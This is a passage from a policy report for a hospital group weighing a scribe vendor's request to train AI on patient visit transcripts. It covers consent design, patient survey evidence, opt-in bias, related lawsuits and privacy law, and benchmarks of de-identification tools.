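- what the hospital will remove first, and that some risk of recognition remains;
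- how to withdraw, by what date, and what nobody can undo after training;
- that refusing will not affect care, or the doctor's use of the scribe.

The main part of the consent request can be short: "May we give our scribe company the written transcript of your visit on 12 March, without your name, to train software that it will sell to other hospitals? The company will pay us. Your care will be the same if you say no. You can change your mind until 1 June, but after that we may not be able to remove what the software has learned." The remaining details can go on a second page.

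Patients also need time to decide. In focus groups for *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), British participants asked for time to reflect, no emotional pressure, and the option of withdrawing later. Lawrence and colleagues suggest telling patients about a scribe before the visit and confirming their decision in the room. The group could send its request for consent to training through its patient portal a few days after the visit, when patients know what they said and the doctor isn't waiting for an answer. Patients who don't use the portal would need a letter or a call.

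A trained staff member with a written answer to each likely question would sometimes be a better person than a doctor to ask patients for consent. Huang and colleagues found that many of the Toronto physicians struggled to answer patients' questions about where scribe data went and who could see it.

A patient's consent does not cover everyone in the transcript. Mrs Tasker can agree for herself, and the group can ask her husband because he spoke, but her brother Ray doesn't know the recording exists. The group can't realistically trace everyone patients mention, so it should remove what patients say about relatives where it can and leave out transcripts in which a relative's story is the main subject. A parent normally decides for a young child. Participants in Kuo and colleagues' study were most cautious about a scenario that involved a child's data, a company and a transfer abroad.

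### What patients say

Lawrence and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the wording of a request affects whether patients consent. They surveyed patients of NYU Langone, a New York health system, who had experience of ambient scribes. After a brief description of the scribe, 81.6% consented to it. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, only 55.3% did. Three quarters were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 59.2% did not want the vendor to have their data. The published figures don't show how patients felt about AI training specifically, though one doctor recalled learning that the product team would store the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology, and said this "didn't make me comfortable". The patients were young (37 on average) and unusually well educated, so the percentages may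 not hold elsewhere.

Vendors can cite a much more favourable figure from Kaiser Permanente, where staff told patients about the scribe through signs or a verbal explanation. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused it, over more than 2.5 million uses. But when Kaiser Permanente surveyed 118 patients after visits with the scribe, 8% felt some discomfort. British general practitioners report more refusals. According to *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), 63% of the 141 GPs who used scribes routinely asked for consent, and up to 10% of their patients declined. All of these patients were deciding about a note for their own care, so the Kaiser figure doesn't measure whether patients would agree to the use of their data for training.

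Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025) come closer to the question of training in *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*. They analysed a Canadian survey about scientists using people's health data for AI research. With informed consent, 64.7% of respondents were comfortable with this, compared with 47.4% when the data were de-identified but consent had not been sought. De-identification evidently did not make up for the lack of consent. The survey asked only about scientists, however, and people might be less comfortable with a company using their data.

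Smaller studies help to explain such answers. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) describes American patients' discussions of imagined AI tools for heart care, such as a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. Some patients saw no need for consent, some would have given it once, and others wanted to decide every time. They worried more about data going to third parties than about their own care team using it. Kuo and colleagues' participants were most willing to share limited data with a university for a defined cancer study. They distrusted companies but did not rule out sharing data with them if there were strict safeguards and patients benefited.

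*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on the most recent large survey, which covered adults in the United States. It found that 72% think it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about AI in their care, 72% want to know if AI takes notes during an appointment, and 63% want more say over the use of AI in their care. The published questions do not mention training AI on patients' data (Pew Research Center, 2026). They do show that 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

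| Evidence | Participants | Did it cover training? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | 103 patients and 18 clinicians, New York, 2024 | Indirectly, through sharing data with the vendor |
| Kaiser's refusal rate | Over 2.5 million scribe uses, Northern California, 2023–24 | No, only use in care |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 6,904 Canadians, late 2023 | Nearly: health data in AI research |
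| Stroud and colleagues | 42 US patients in three online focus groups, late 2022 | Mainly use in care |
| Kuo and colleagues | 41 UK adults in eight online focus groups, 2024 | Nearly: sharing health data for AI research |
| Yam and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | No, only use in care |

None of these researchers report asking patients whether a scribe company may train a commercial product on their consultations. The group could find out fairly cheaply how its patients would respond by sending the request to a few hundred of them before deciding about the rest.

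### The case for separate opt-in consent

Larrauri and colleagues argue that companies should not train AI on therapy transcripts without a separate, explicit opt-in. They compare the practice to the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells researchers took without her consent in 1951 and grew indefinitely. Patient data can also persist once they are part of a model, and developers can combine them with other data to draw conclusions that nobody foresaw. An employer or insurer might use these to identify people with costly conditions. Larrauri and colleagues consider de-identification insufficient because re-identification gets easier as more datasets become available to link. They think companies have strong commercial reasons to collect as much data as possible, so they want regulators, insurers and health systems to require the opt-in.

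Their second proposal is to give patients authority over the rules. Organisations such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, would help place patients in leadership roles on governance boards, audit panels and data ethics boards. This addresses a weakness in individual consent, which lets a patient accept or refuse the terms but not change them. A board could insist on a shorter retention period for everyone and consider harms to groups, which an individual signature does nothing to prevent.

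Larrauri and colleagues concede that an opt-in may create barriers for some users, that patient-led governance may slow innovation, and that informed consent records what patients were told rather than what they understood. Their argument rests partly on therapy being more stigmatised than routine care, so it applies less strongly to the hospital group, where most visits are routine. But people discuss mental health in routine appointments too. Mrs Tasker talked about her antidepressant and her drinking during a visit that no clinic would list as therapy.

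#### "Nobody can ask 100,000 people"

Hospitals and companies often object that consent on this scale is impractical. Larrauri and colleagues answer that therapy transcripts differ from records of routine care, which explains why consent matters more for transcripts but not how to obtain it. The objection has some force for old transcripts, since patients move, die or ignore letters. Doctors also resent the work. One told Lawrence and colleagues that explaining and obtaining consent was "a waste of time" when every second of the visit counted.

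The case against asking each patient for consent is much weaker for new visits. The hospital already contacts patients to confirm appointments, and staff who can ask permission to use a scribe can also ask permission to use the conversation for training. In one of the intake studies reviewed by de Man and colleagues, a hospital asked 15,789 people for consent at registration, and 92% agreed. The vendor could wait a year and train on conversations from patients who had agreed.

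#### "The willing patients are not typical"

Consent bias occurs when people who agree differ systematically from those who don't. De Man and colleagues found only one study that compared opt-in and opt-out directly. In that study, researchers in Australia wrote to mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records, and randomly assigned 564 to opt-in and 565 to opt-out. The consent rates were 21% for opt-in and 96% for opt-out. All 120 mothers who answered the opt-in letter agreed, and only 25 in the opt-out group refused. Most of the difference arose because mothers who didn't reply were counted as not consenting in the opt-in group and as consenting in the opt-out group.

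The mothers who opted in were not typical. Those with a university education were over three times as likely to do so as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers in the highest income band were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Under the opt-out, neither education nor income made a significant difference. Other opt-in studies in the review found gaps related to illness:

- In New Zealand, 13% of breast cancer patients without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, against 3% of those who consented. Some may never have received the form.
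- Among Dutch patients prescribed an epilepsy drug, those who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely not to consent.
- Among British patients with anaemia, those who did not consent were more likely to be over 60, female and from deprived areas.

Researchers disagree about how much consent bias matters. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* (2024) presents it as a reason for waivers, but also cites Rothstein and Shoben, who think the problem is overestimated and that statistical methods can correct it. For a scribe, the effect depends on whether the developer has enough conversations of each kind, whereas a researcher estimating how common a disease is needs a representative sample. Giving extra weight to a small group's transcripts can help, but it can't make up for accents or illnesses that are missing altogether.

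The vendor's data was probably skewed before anyone mentioned using it for training. Some of the New York doctors relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe. One did not use it with a man who had a heavy accent, and another said it did not support Spanish, the language of three quarters of that doctor's patients. A vendor that objects to consent because it worries about unrepresentative data should also fix these gaps.

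#### "Other patients will benefit"

Patients often accept this argument when the benefit is specific. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (2025) describes interviews, focus groups and a survey with 83 volunteers about an AI project to predict strokes from routine health records. Nearly all accepted an opt-out, on conditions that included using the data only for research and not selling them. A commercial scribe would not meet those conditions. It might still help patients by giving doctors more time, so the group could reasonably make the argument if the vendor published its results or charged public clinics less. Without terms like these, patients would be donating their data to a company, which should have to get their permission first.

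### The hospital group's 100,000 transcripts

Suppose each transcript comes from a different patient, and 20,000 of them come from the poorest districts. For an opt-in by post or portal, 40% is a plausible rate, roughly midway between the Australian mothers' 21% and the 57% average for postal requests. For an opt-out, a 5% refusal rate is plausible, slightly above the Australian study's 4.4%. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the British privacy campaign medConfidential, puts English opt-outs at 3% or 5%. The table assumes that patients in the poorest districts are less likely to agree under either form, although the Australian study found no significant income gap under the opt-out.

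| | Transcripts held | Left after opt-in | Left after opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest districts | 20,000 | 5,000 (25%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| Other districts | 80,000 | 35,000 (about 44%) | 77,000 (about 96%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Share from poorest districts | 20% | 12.5% | 18.9% |

The opt-in loses 60,000 transcripts, and the share from patients in the poorest districts falls by more than a third. The earlier studies suggest that people with less education, more serious illness or a prescription for antidepressants could also be underrepresented. The vendor could restore the balance between districts by using all 5,000 transcripts from the poorest ones and only 20,000 of the others. That would leave 25,000, which may be enough to fine-tune a scribe. Rebalancing would not correct for unrecorded differences, such as if patients did not opt in because they had talked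 about drinking.

The opt-out keeps nearly all the transcripts, but some of the 95,000 come from people who never opened the message. Objections could also be more common than in the research studies, because a company would profit. If 15% refused, 85,000 transcripts would remain. People who refuse do not necessarily oppose the project. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 42% of people who had opted out supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of respondents on average.

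For the existing American transcripts, an opt-out with a direct message to every patient seems defensible for ordinary visits if the group has de-identified the text and patients have several weeks to object. Mental health visits should require an opt-in, as should conversations like Mrs Tasker's, which the group could find by searching ordinary visits for psychiatric drugs and mentions of addiction. The search will miss some, which is another reason to make objecting easy. For new visits, the group has no good reason to rely on silence and should ask each patient for consent to the scribe and, separately, for consent to training. Before any of this, it should have the vendor test how much better a model performs when trained on 95,000 transcripts instead of 25,000. If the difference is small, the group can use an opt-in for everyone.

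## Learning from disputes over recordings, records and terms of service

Organisations that reuse patients' words usually believe they have permission, but some have still ended up in court or in the news. The hospital group can compare its own paperwork with theirs before it answers the vendor. Because few of these disputes have produced a judgment, much of what the public knows about them is still allegation.

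### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis, some of them suicidal. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) covers the charity's history with the company Loris.ai. The charity first analysed its messages to improve its own service. For example, software learned which words suggested self-harm and prompted the volunteer with a suitable question. The charity later shared anonymised conversations with university researchers, whose proposals went to an outside ethics committee.

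It also licensed data to Loris.ai, its for-profit subsidiary, to train AI that handles customer service messages. Texters had received a link to the terms of service, which allowed the charity to share data. Danah Boyd, who had chaired the charity's board, admitted knowing "darn straight that no one would read it". According to Eysenbach, the charity had initially said it would never share data with commercial organisations.

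The charity could cite the terms and the anonymisation in its defence, but neither helped much once Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. A member of the Federal Communications Commission demanded that it stop, and within three days the charity had ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data. No court ruled on whether the terms amounted to consent.

Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the charity's guidelines for sharing data with academics, still defends those guidelines. But the ethics committee members who helped write them apparently had no say in the Loris deal. The hospital group may have a similar gap if its research committee reviews university requests while its business office handles vendor requests.

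### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago Medical Center gave Google several years of patients' records for research on predicting medical events, and the two announced their partnership in 2017. The university had removed names and other identifiers but left in treatment dates and free-text notes. Its agreement with Google prohibited any attempt to identify patients.

Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019. He had signed a form acknowledging that the hospital might use his information for research, and the hospital's privacy notice promised not to sell that information without his written permission. He argued that the university had in effect sold his records, because it received a licence to use the models that Google trained on them. He also argued that Google could identify him by matching the treatment dates to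 location data from his phone.

The university and Google replied that the law allowed this research and that Dinerstein had lost nothing. The trial judge thought the licence might plausibly count as payment, but dismissed the case in 2020 because Dinerstein had not shown any financial loss. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Dinerstein did not meet this requirement. He did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to, and the contract prohibited it from doing so. The court also held that a broken promise is not an injury by itself.

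The appeals court never decided whether the university had kept its promises, so its decision is not approval for sharing records. State courts also have their own rules about who may sue, but in federal court the need to show an injury remains a serious obstacle. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients’ Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed claims that patient portals had passed health information to Google, partly because the patients had not shown a concrete injury.

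### Four lawsuits over the Abridge scribe

Between November 2025 and November 2026, patients filed at least four lawsuits over hospitals' use of Abridge. All four are proposed class actions, in which a few named people ask to sue on behalf of many others. A judge must certify the class before a case can proceed as a class action.

Press reports can be imprecise about the status of these cases. Van Alstin writes that the Dayton Children's case "has been awarded class-action status", but WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports only that the parent filed it as a class action. Certification normally takes many months, so a judge is very unlikely to have granted it within days. Press and law-firm accounts describe no ruling on whether any of the four hospital systems broke the law. Anyone citing these cases should first check the docket, the court's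 own list of filings and orders.

#### Sharp HealthCare

Sharp, a San Diego health system, began using Abridge's scribe in April 2025. In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, de Marco reports that Jose Saucedo says he learned only from reading the doctor's notes that the scribe had recorded his July appointment. He alleges that the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. He also alleges that Abridge's employees could review it. His lawyers estimate that the scribe may have recorded more than 100,000 Sharp patients.

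His most serious allegation is that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when nobody had asked them. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a similar allegation in another California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*. No court has decided whether either allegation is true. A false statement about consent could easily get into a chart if a clinic put the sentence in its note template to save doctors from typing it, because it would then appear whether or not the doctor had asked.

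Sharp responded that patient safety and privacy were its "top priorities", but that it could not comment on the lawsuit, ArcaMax reports.

#### Sutter Health and MemorialCare

Three patients sued these two California health systems in federal court in April 2026. Their complaint, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that they received no clear notice that an AI system would record their appointments and send the audio to outside servers. It also alleges that the hospitals wanted to save doctors time and bill for more services.

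The patients' claim about training is much weaker. They allege only "upon information and belief" that Abridge kept the recordings, and that its handling of them "may involve" access for purposes that include improving its models. The first phrase means that they believe something but lack direct knowledge of it. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a California judge recently dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant because the users had not specified what data Google accessed, though they may amend the suit. The patients' claim that they were recorded without consent does not depend on what Abridge did with the recordings afterwards.

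The patients did not sue Abridge, the vendor of the scribe that the hospitals chose to use. A hospital that relies on its vendor to obtain patients' consent may have to defend a lawsuit alone.

#### Allegheny Health Network and Dayton Children's Hospital

The Allegheny suit concerns a Pittsburgh health system's use of Abridge. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the claim that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

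The Dayton case is closer to the hospital group's situation because the parent's allegations cover product improvement as well as recording. According to Van Alstin, she also alleges that the hospital sometimes left out details about AI training when it asked parents for consent. If she is right, parents who knowingly accepted the scribe could also have a complaint. She wants the court to stop the hospital from using the scribe and to award damages.

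The hospital, which disputes the allegations, describes its technology as "secure, HIPAA-compliant". That could be true without answering her complaint about consent.

### Why patients use wiretap and confidentiality laws

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so their lawyers need other laws. California has passed new laws on AI in healthcare, but Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* explains that these deal more with disclosure and deception than with recording in the exam room. Older laws fit the complaint better and set damages in advance. The patients in the Sutter case rely on three of them, among other claims:

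| Law | What it prohibits | Damages the patients cite |
|---|---|---|
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Intentionally recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if greater |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Disclosing medical information without authorisation, or negligently releasing it | $1,000 without proof of loss, plus any actual loss |
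| Federal Wiretap Act | Intentionally intercepting a conversation | Up to $10,000 |

If a court certified a class of 100,000 Sharp patients and found one $5,000 violation for each, the damages would total $500 million. No court has awarded anything near that amount over a scribe, but the possibility gives hospitals a reason to settle. The law firm Alston & Bird, which has analysed the Sutter case, notes that patients' lawyers previously used the same laws to obtain settlements over tracking software on hospital websites.

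These laws also help patients with the problem that defeated Dinerstein. He had to show how sharing records that did not name him caused harm, whereas a secretly recorded patient can argue that the recording itself was the harm. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois accepted a version of this argument in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. A caller to a dental clinic claimed that the telephone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe her call without her knowledge. Farley and Saladrigas report that the judge let her bring the claim because secret listening resembles a long-established kind of privacy violation.

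She lost anyway, because the federal act exempts communication service providers when they intercept calls in the ordinary course of their business, and the judge decided that AI transcription was part of RingCentral's service. A scribe vendor would find this exemption harder to use in an exam room, because it does not carry the conversation between doctor and patient.

Hospitals have another defence under the federal act, which generally lets anyone taking part in a conversation record it or allow someone else to. A doctor's agreement may therefore be enough, unless the recording was made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California and Pennsylvania generally require everyone's consent, but Ohio requires only one participant's, so the Dayton parent can't rely on the state wiretap rule that helps patients in the other three cases. A confidentiality claim may work better in Ohio, because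 the state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that patients can sue a hospital for disclosing their medical information without permission.

Confidentiality claims can also fail if patients don't allege that an unauthorised person actually looked at their records. In 2014 a California appeals court ordered the dismissal of claims against Sutter for this reason, after a computer holding about four million patients' records was stolen. This may be why Saucedo's lawyers emphasise that Abridge's employees could review the audio. If only software processed it, Sharp would have a better argument that nobody breached Saucedo's confidentiality.

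Washington's Supreme Court has also limited the state's privacy act, ruling that it does not stop Seattle Children's Hospital from using Meta's tracking software on its public website (Law360, *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*). The decision probably doesn't help hospitals that use scribes, because a private consultation is much more clearly a confidential conversation than a visit to a public website.

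In states that require everyone's consent, a hospital also has to consider the other people in the room. Mrs Tasker's husband spoke during her visit, so her agreement alone would not have been enough in California. Alston & Bird advise providers to check that spouses and carers know about the recording.

### When the vendor could reuse the recording

Software vendors often argue that they are like the maker of a tape recorder, who does not listen in when a company uses the machine to record its own calls. California judges disagree about when this argument works. Some consider whether the vendor actually used the conversation for its own purposes. Others apply the "capability test" and consider only whether the vendor could use it that way.

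*Ambriz v. Google*, a February 2025 decision by Judge Rita Lin in a California federal court, applied the capability test. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's call-centre software had transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the agents. Google argued that it only supplied a tool, and that its terms prevented it from training AI on the calls unless its business customer agreed. The judge saw this condition as a reason to let the case continue, because it implied that Google could use the calls with the customer's permission. She was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so she assumed the callers' allegations were true and did not find that Google had trained on anyone's call.

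In November 2025, another California federal judge took the same approach in *Valencia v. Invoca*, but acknowledged that other courts disagree. The callers in that case alleged that the vendor could use their conversations and had done so. Farley and Saladrigas caution that no clear rule has emerged from these early decisions.

If the hospital group has clinics in California, agreeing to the vendor's request could therefore create a legal risk even if the vendor never trains a model. Once the contract allows reuse, a patient could argue that the vendor was a third party to every visit it recorded from then on. Leaving out the reuse clause would help, but under *Ambriz* it might not be enough if the contract lets the group give permission later. The group would have a stronger defence if the vendor's systems deleted the audio as soon as the doctor approved the note and the vendor's staff could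 not open the transcripts.

The capability test matters less in cases like the one against Sutter. The patients there rely on a section of the California act that prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so they can bring their claim against the hospital regardless of its vendor's capabilities. The test is likely to matter more in telephone and video visits, and in any suit against a vendor. Getting consent from everyone in the conversation protects both the hospital and the vendor better than an argument about capability.

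CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California doctors, warns that complying with HIPAA is not enough and offers a script for asking permission. The doctor tells the patient that an AI tool will record the conversation to draft a medical note, that this is optional, and that refusing won't affect their care. The script is a good way to ask for permission to record, but it does not mention AI training, so a hospital would still have to ask about that separately.

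### Whether patients can get the audio

Gail Renee Raphael tried to obtain the recording an AI scribe had made of a telehealth visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. A trial judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled that she had no right to it. According to the AMA, the judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* reasoned that the audio served an administrative purpose, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The AMA is not a neutral source, because it had joined a brief opposing access. The county court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

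Doctors have a reasonable argument for this result. If every patient could demand the audio, clinics might have to keep recordings they would otherwise delete, which hackers could then steal. But the ruling makes it harder for patients to challenge what the scribe wrote. In a dispute like Saucedo's, the audio could show whether anyone asked for his consent, but a patient might have to sue to hear it.

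The ruling could also cause trouble for a hospital that wants to reuse recordings. If the hospital refuses to give patients the audio on the grounds that it is only a temporary aid to writing notes, it will struggle to justify letting the vendor keep the same audio to build a product.

### Warning signs

Several of these disputes involve the same problems, and the hospital group can check its own files for them before it answers the vendor.

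| Warning sign | Where it came up | What the group can check |
|---|---|---|
| The new use contradicts an earlier promise | Crisis Text Line had ruled out commercial sharing | Old web pages, press releases and the words staff used to introduce the scribe |
| The record of consent may not reflect a real conversation | Saucedo alleges this against Sharp | Whether the note template adds the sentence by itself, and whether doctors can be heard asking in a sample of visits |
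| The custodian benefits in a way patients don't know about | Crisis Text Line owned a stake in the result; the University of Chicago received a licence | Discounts, shares, licences and free software as well as payments |
| People find out by accident | Saucedo read his notes; the public learned about Loris from Politico | Whether every patient will hear from the group before training starts |
| The vendor may reuse data in ways the hospital has not examined | The Dayton parent alleges product improvement | Whether the contract, the vendor's settings and its advertising agree |

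A doctor may ask for consent before starting the recording, so a transcript without the question does not prove that the doctor failed to ask. But if the question is missing from nearly every transcript at one clinic while every note records consent, the group should interview the staff and keep that clinic's transcripts out of the project until it has an explanation.

Farley and Saladrigas report that patients' lawyers search vendors' websites for claims about training on customers' conversations, and use published customer lists to find hospitals to sue. The group should therefore check its own vendor's advertising. If it says the software "learns from every visit", the group should find out what that means before a patient's lawyer asks.

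## Removing identifiers from transcripts, notes and audio

Suppose the hospital group decides to clean the transcripts itself before the vendor's developers see them. Doing this by hand is out of the question. Two annotators spent more than 47 hours on just 102 Dutch intensive-care notes, as Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*. At that pace, 100,000 transcripts would take about 46,000 hours. Software therefore has to do most of the work, in roughly this order:

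1. Find the identifiers in the text.
2. Replace them with blanks, labels or invented details.
3. Shift the dates.
4. Treat any audio, or withhold it.
5. Have people check a sample.

### Finding the identifiers

The oldest tools use rules to search for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and to look words up in lists of names and places. They are fast and predictable, but they miss anything the rule writers did not anticipate. A trained recogniser is a model that has learned from labelled examples to mark names, places and dates. It uses the surrounding words, so it can learn to distinguish a person called "Ray" from the "ray" in "X-ray". A general-purpose language model needs no special training, because the custodian can describe in a prompt what to remove.

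Researchers score all three with the same measures. Recall is the share of true identifiers that a tool removes. Precision is the share of its removals that were true identifiers. Suppose a transcript contains 20 identifiers, and a tool removes 24 items, 18 of which are identifiers. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/24, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

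The F1 score here is 0.82. F1 gives missed identifiers and unnecessary removals equal weight, but a custodian usually shouldn't, because a missed surname can expose a patient, while an unnecessary removal normally loses only a word or two of text. It makes more sense to choose a tool by its recall and then check what information its unnecessary removals delete.

### Eight language models on cancer notes

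In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from the paediatric cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Each model received a prompt listing the Safe Harbor categories and returned each note with labels in place of the identifiers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, averaging 0.918 over five runs. In the main run, its recall was 96.0% and its precision 88.3%. DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall, at 98.3%, but it removed text unnecessarily 2,264 times, compared with 679 for Sonnet. Two purpose-built tools did much worse. Stanford's TiDE had a recall of 75.9% (F1 0.779), and OpenMed PII had a recall of 80.1% (F1 0.743). TiDE normally works with a list of each patient's real details, which the researchers withheld so that every system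 had the same input. On a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, the language models had a smaller lead, with an F1 of 0.894 against 0.866.

In its main run, Sonnet missed 211 identifiers. Of these, 61 were local identifiers, made up of 38 abbreviations of institutions (such as "TCH" for the hospital itself), 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. Without an explanation, a model can easily mistake "TCH" for a medical term. When the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, these misses fell from 61 to 13. Overall recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because the model also began removing clinical details. A third prompt, with examples of what to leave alone, raised precision to 82.9%, with recall at 96.9%. The researchers wrote these prompts after studying mistakes on the same notes,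 so the gains at another hospital will probably be smaller. They also tried 14 arrangements in which models checked or voted on each other's work, but none had a better F1 than a single model with a good prompt.

The human answer key was also incomplete. The models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 instances and found that all were true identifiers. The researchers then corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers. On those notes, the basic prompt's recall dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%. Because these notes are not typical, 84.7% is not an estimate of recall across the hospital. A vendor that quotes 97% recall should be able to say who made its answer key and whether they knew the hospital's abbreviations.

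### From 211 misses to 211,000

Sonnet's 211 misses in 100 notes come to about two per note. If the same rate applied to the hospital group's corpus, the calculation would be:

100,000 documents × 2.11 missed identifiers = 211,000 missed identifiers

Dates made up 72.1% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, because a cancer record gives the date of nearly every test and treatment. A missed date seldom identifies anyone by itself, and one note can contain several misses, so the number of missed identifiers is not a count of exposed patients.

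The high share of dates can also make a tool look safer than it is, because dates are fairly easy to find and raise the average recall. Recall for names was only 92.8% with the basic prompt. Names were 22.3% of the identifiers, or about 1,190, which implies roughly 85 missed mentions of a name in 100 notes and, at that rate, 85,000 in 100,000. Some of these would be staff names or repeated mentions of the same person. The group should therefore ask the vendor for a more useful figure, the number of transcripts that still contain at least one patient's or relative's name.

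The Texas rate may not apply to transcripts. They probably contain fewer full dates, because people rarely say them aloud, and more remarks about jobs, schools and relatives.

### Tools that run inside the hospital

The Texas researchers used a cloud service under a HIPAA contract that barred it from keeping the notes or training on them. A hospital that doesn't want to send its text to another company can run a smaller model on its own computers.

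*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes an open-source tool that combines rules, a trained recogniser and a language model small enough to run mostly on one graphics card. In its most cautious setting, the tool removes anything that any of the three flags, and returns nothing if one of them fails. On a set of nursing notes, this setting missed 10 of 889 identifiers. Its precision was 54%, but because identifiers are rare in the notes, it removed only 0.57% of the other text. An older rule-based tool, which its makers had developed on these same notes, missed 24, but the difference was too small to be statistically clear. Burkin, an independent researcher, built and tested the new tool alone, so someone else needs to repeat the result.

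Burkin also asked the language model to check its own findings and drop the mistakes. The model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Self-checking made the tool much worse in this test, although a vendor may present it as an extra safeguard.

In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) had a large Google model label about 13,000 Stanford notes, then used the labels to train a cheaper model small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. They estimated that running the large model over Stanford's entire archive would cost about $694,000. The small model found 88% of the identifiers in a varied set of 1,381 notes, but only 55% of locations. It found 79% of hospital names at Stanford and 39% in an older public collection from elsewhere. A tool that works well at one hospital may therefore miss the names of clinics and buildings at another.

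| System | Test notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic prompt (Palacios and colleagues) | 100 cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Layered local tool, cautious setting (Burkin) | 1,307 nursing notes | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Same tool without the trained recogniser (Burkin) | 1,307 nursing notes | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Small local model (Posada and colleagues) | 1,381 varied notes | 88% | 89% |

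These rows are not a ranking, because both the notes and the scoring rules differ. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the tool flags any part of it, while Posada and colleagues require the tool to flag at least 80% of its characters.

### Few tests on spoken dialogue

All of these results come from written notes. Few tests use conversations, and the main ones do not use real consultations. Roller and colleagues trace the removal of identifiers from audio to a study of telephone conversations from two standard speech collections, and say that dialogue has since received less attention than documents. Their dataset has 147 invented dialogues in each of 11 languages, including therapy sessions, medical histories and emergency calls. They turned the dialogues into synthetic speech and transcribed it, so that developers can also test their tools on transcription errors, such as "Tasker" becoming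 "task her", which a rule that searches for the name would miss.

Using the labels in a dialogue dataset to decide what to delete can also remove too much. Roller and colleagues count medicines as products and "brother" as a social relationship. A tool that deleted every type on their list would remove the sertraline from Mrs Tasker's transcript, along with the family history of drinking. The group would have to decide which types to delete.

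No vendor can therefore cite a published recall figure that clearly applies to the group's transcripts. The group will have to measure its own.

### Patients whose details the tools miss

Average recall can hide differences between patients. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained several models on American discharge summaries containing invented American identifiers, then tested them on English notes with names, addresses and phone numbers in the style of other languages. BERT, a widely used type of model, found 99% of the American identifiers but 83% of the French ones, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish and 75% of the Bengali. Differences in recall between men's and women's names were mostly small.

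A much larger model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, found at least 95% of identifiers in each of the five groups, but it processed only about 10 words a second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT. If the group's transcripts averaged 1,500 words, Llama would need nearly six months to process them on the researchers' equipment, and BERT less than a day. But when the researchers retrained BERT on identifiers from all these backgrounds, its recall rose above 99% for every one of them.

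Software generated all the identifiers in this experiment, so the results show a weakness in the models but not how often it affects real patients. Palacios and colleagues could not compare patient groups because the details that would have defined the groups were among those they removed. The language of the notes also matters. In the Dutch study, GPT-4o missed 310 of 879 identifiers when given a short prompt.

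### Blanks, labels or realistic substitutes

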